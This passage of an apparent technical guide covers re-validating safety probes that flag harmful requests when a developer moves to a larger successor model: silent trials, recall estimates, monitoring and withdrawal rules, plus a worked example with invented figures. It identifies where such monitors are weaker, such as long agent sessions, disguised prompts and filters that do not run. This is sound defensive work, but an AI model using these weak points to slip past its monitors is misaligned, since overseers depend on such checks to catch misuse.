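The silent trial measures how often the probe flags the successor's real traffic, which may differ from both the test set and the old model's traffic. Once the probe is active, its errors can affect many users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% after launch to reduce false alarms. Anthropic may have chosen to start cautiously, but a silent trial could have shown in advance how many legitimate users the safeguards would block.

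Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contains. Reviewers could label everything that either the probe or the text-only classifier flags. Suppose the text-only classifier catches 70 attacks and the probe catches 60 of them, or 86%. This is a fair estimate of the probe's recall if the two classifiers miss attacks independently. In practice, both probably miss the best-disguised attacks, so the probe's true recall is likely to be lower.

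The trial should last at least a week, since weekday and weekend traffic differ. A large service may collect enough harmless prompts in minutes, but they could all come from one time zone.

### Step 6: keep checking and decide when to withdraw the probe

The simplest check is whether the probe is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A developer could catch such gaps by sending a few known attacks through every product and internal tool each day and triggering an alert if any attack doesn't receive a score.

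The flag rate is easy to monitor, but statistical significance is a poor guide to when to act. If a service expects 100,000 flags a day, chance alone would change the total by only about 300, so almost any real change in traffic will be significant. The developer should instead set limits based on the consequences of a change, such as investigating if the rate halves or doubles, and give a fall as much attention as a rise.

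Each month, the developer should test the probe on newly collected attacks and label a sample of its flags. If a sound probe has a 2.5% chance of failing each test, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one of the 12 tests in a year. After a failure, the developer should therefore retest the probe on new cases and use a stricter safeguard until the result is known.

The withdrawal rule should specify what counts as failure, who makes the decision and what replaces the probe. The developer could switch to a text-only classifier, which costs more to run, or send the affected traffic back to the source model, for which the old probe's test results still apply. Developers can already reroute traffic this way. On most interfaces, Anthropic sends requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

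### Cost, speed and scarce positives

This testing requires little computation for a developer that can train a large model. Running 21,000 prompts of 2,000 tokens each through a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly two hours on one chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Very long agent sessions would take more. Reviewers' time is likely to be the larger expense. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on every one of 900 attacks, they need 150 hours. Later models will need less work because reviewers can reuse most labels that depend only on the prompt.

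Release schedules are a more serious constraint. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later, on 9 November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A developer on that schedule can write the claim, build the test set and save the old model's scores before the new model is finished. It can also practise on earlier training snapshots, although only results from the final version count. The silent trial is the main unavoidable delay, and a limited release can overlap with it. Developers sometimes wait when they consider the risk high enough. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested its protections.

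The hardest problem is finding enough real positive cases, especially for rare behaviour such as deception. A small sample can still support a modest claim. If a probe catches all of 29 independent attacks, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall on attacks of that kind is above 90%. With one miss, the same claim requires 46 attacks. Developers can also create cases by writing attacks or training models to misbehave, but the results then apply to artificial cases that may be easier to detect. If the successor shows no examples of the behaviour, the developer should state in the written claim that the probe's recall is unknown.

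### An example: from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters

Suppose a company runs an assistant on a 7-billion-parameter model and is about to move to a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The figures that follow are invented, except the scaling rate. The company's probe catches 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks at a 1% false-positive rate and sends the requests it flags to a second classifier. The larger model is wider, so the old probe's weights don't fit it. The company still has its labelled prompts and uses them to train a native probe on the larger model.

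Before testing, it writes down four conditions:

- Recall must be at least 85% overall.
- Recall must be no more than three points below the old probe's.
- Recall must be at least 80% for each kind of attack.
- The probe must flag no more than 1.5% of harmless prompts.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that, in one model family, each doubling in model size reduced the error of harmful-request probes by about a quarter. If that rate applied here and scores followed bell curves, recall would rise to about 94%. The company treats this figure as a forecast, not as evidence that the probe works.

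The company sets the threshold on one sample of harmless prompts and measures false alarms on another 20,000. The probe flags 230 of these, or 1.15%, with a 95% interval of 1.0% to 1.3%. The company then compares the old and new probes on 900 attacks that it did not use in training.

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Caught by old probe | Caught by new probe | Caught by text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
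| Short and direct | 300 | 291 | 294 | 279 |
| Disguised | 200 | 170 | 172 | 130 |
| Not in English | 200 | 176 | 186 | 158 |
| Long agent sessions | 200 | 176 | 158 | 168 |
| All | 900 | 813 (90.3%) | 810 (90.0%) | 735 (81.7%) |

The old probe caught 33 attacks that the new one missed, and the new one caught 30 that the old one missed. The new probe's recall is 0.3 points lower, with a 95% interval for the change of −2.1 to +1.4 points, so it passes the overall test. But it catches only 79% of the attacks in long agent sessions, which is below the 80% minimum and nine points below the old probe. This shortfall helps explain why overall recall is lower than forecast.

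In the silent trial, the probe flags 2.4% of harmless live traffic, above the 1.5% limit, mostly because users give the larger model longer agent tasks. If scores follow bell curves, raising the threshold enough to meet the limit would reduce recall to about 86%, more than three points below the old probe's.

The company wrote its conditions down to keep itself from relaxing them at this point, so it narrows the claim instead. On the 700 attacks outside long agent sessions, the new probe is ahead, with 652 caught against 637. The company repeats the silent trial without long agent sessions, and the false-positive rate is back within the limit. It releases the model with the new probe for that traffic and the text-only classifier for long sessions, where the classifier caught 84% of the attacks.

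The company then adds long agent sessions to the probe's training data. The 200 test sessions are no longer an independent test of the fix, because the company knows which ones the probe missed. It has to collect new test sessions before the probe can replace the text-only classifier.
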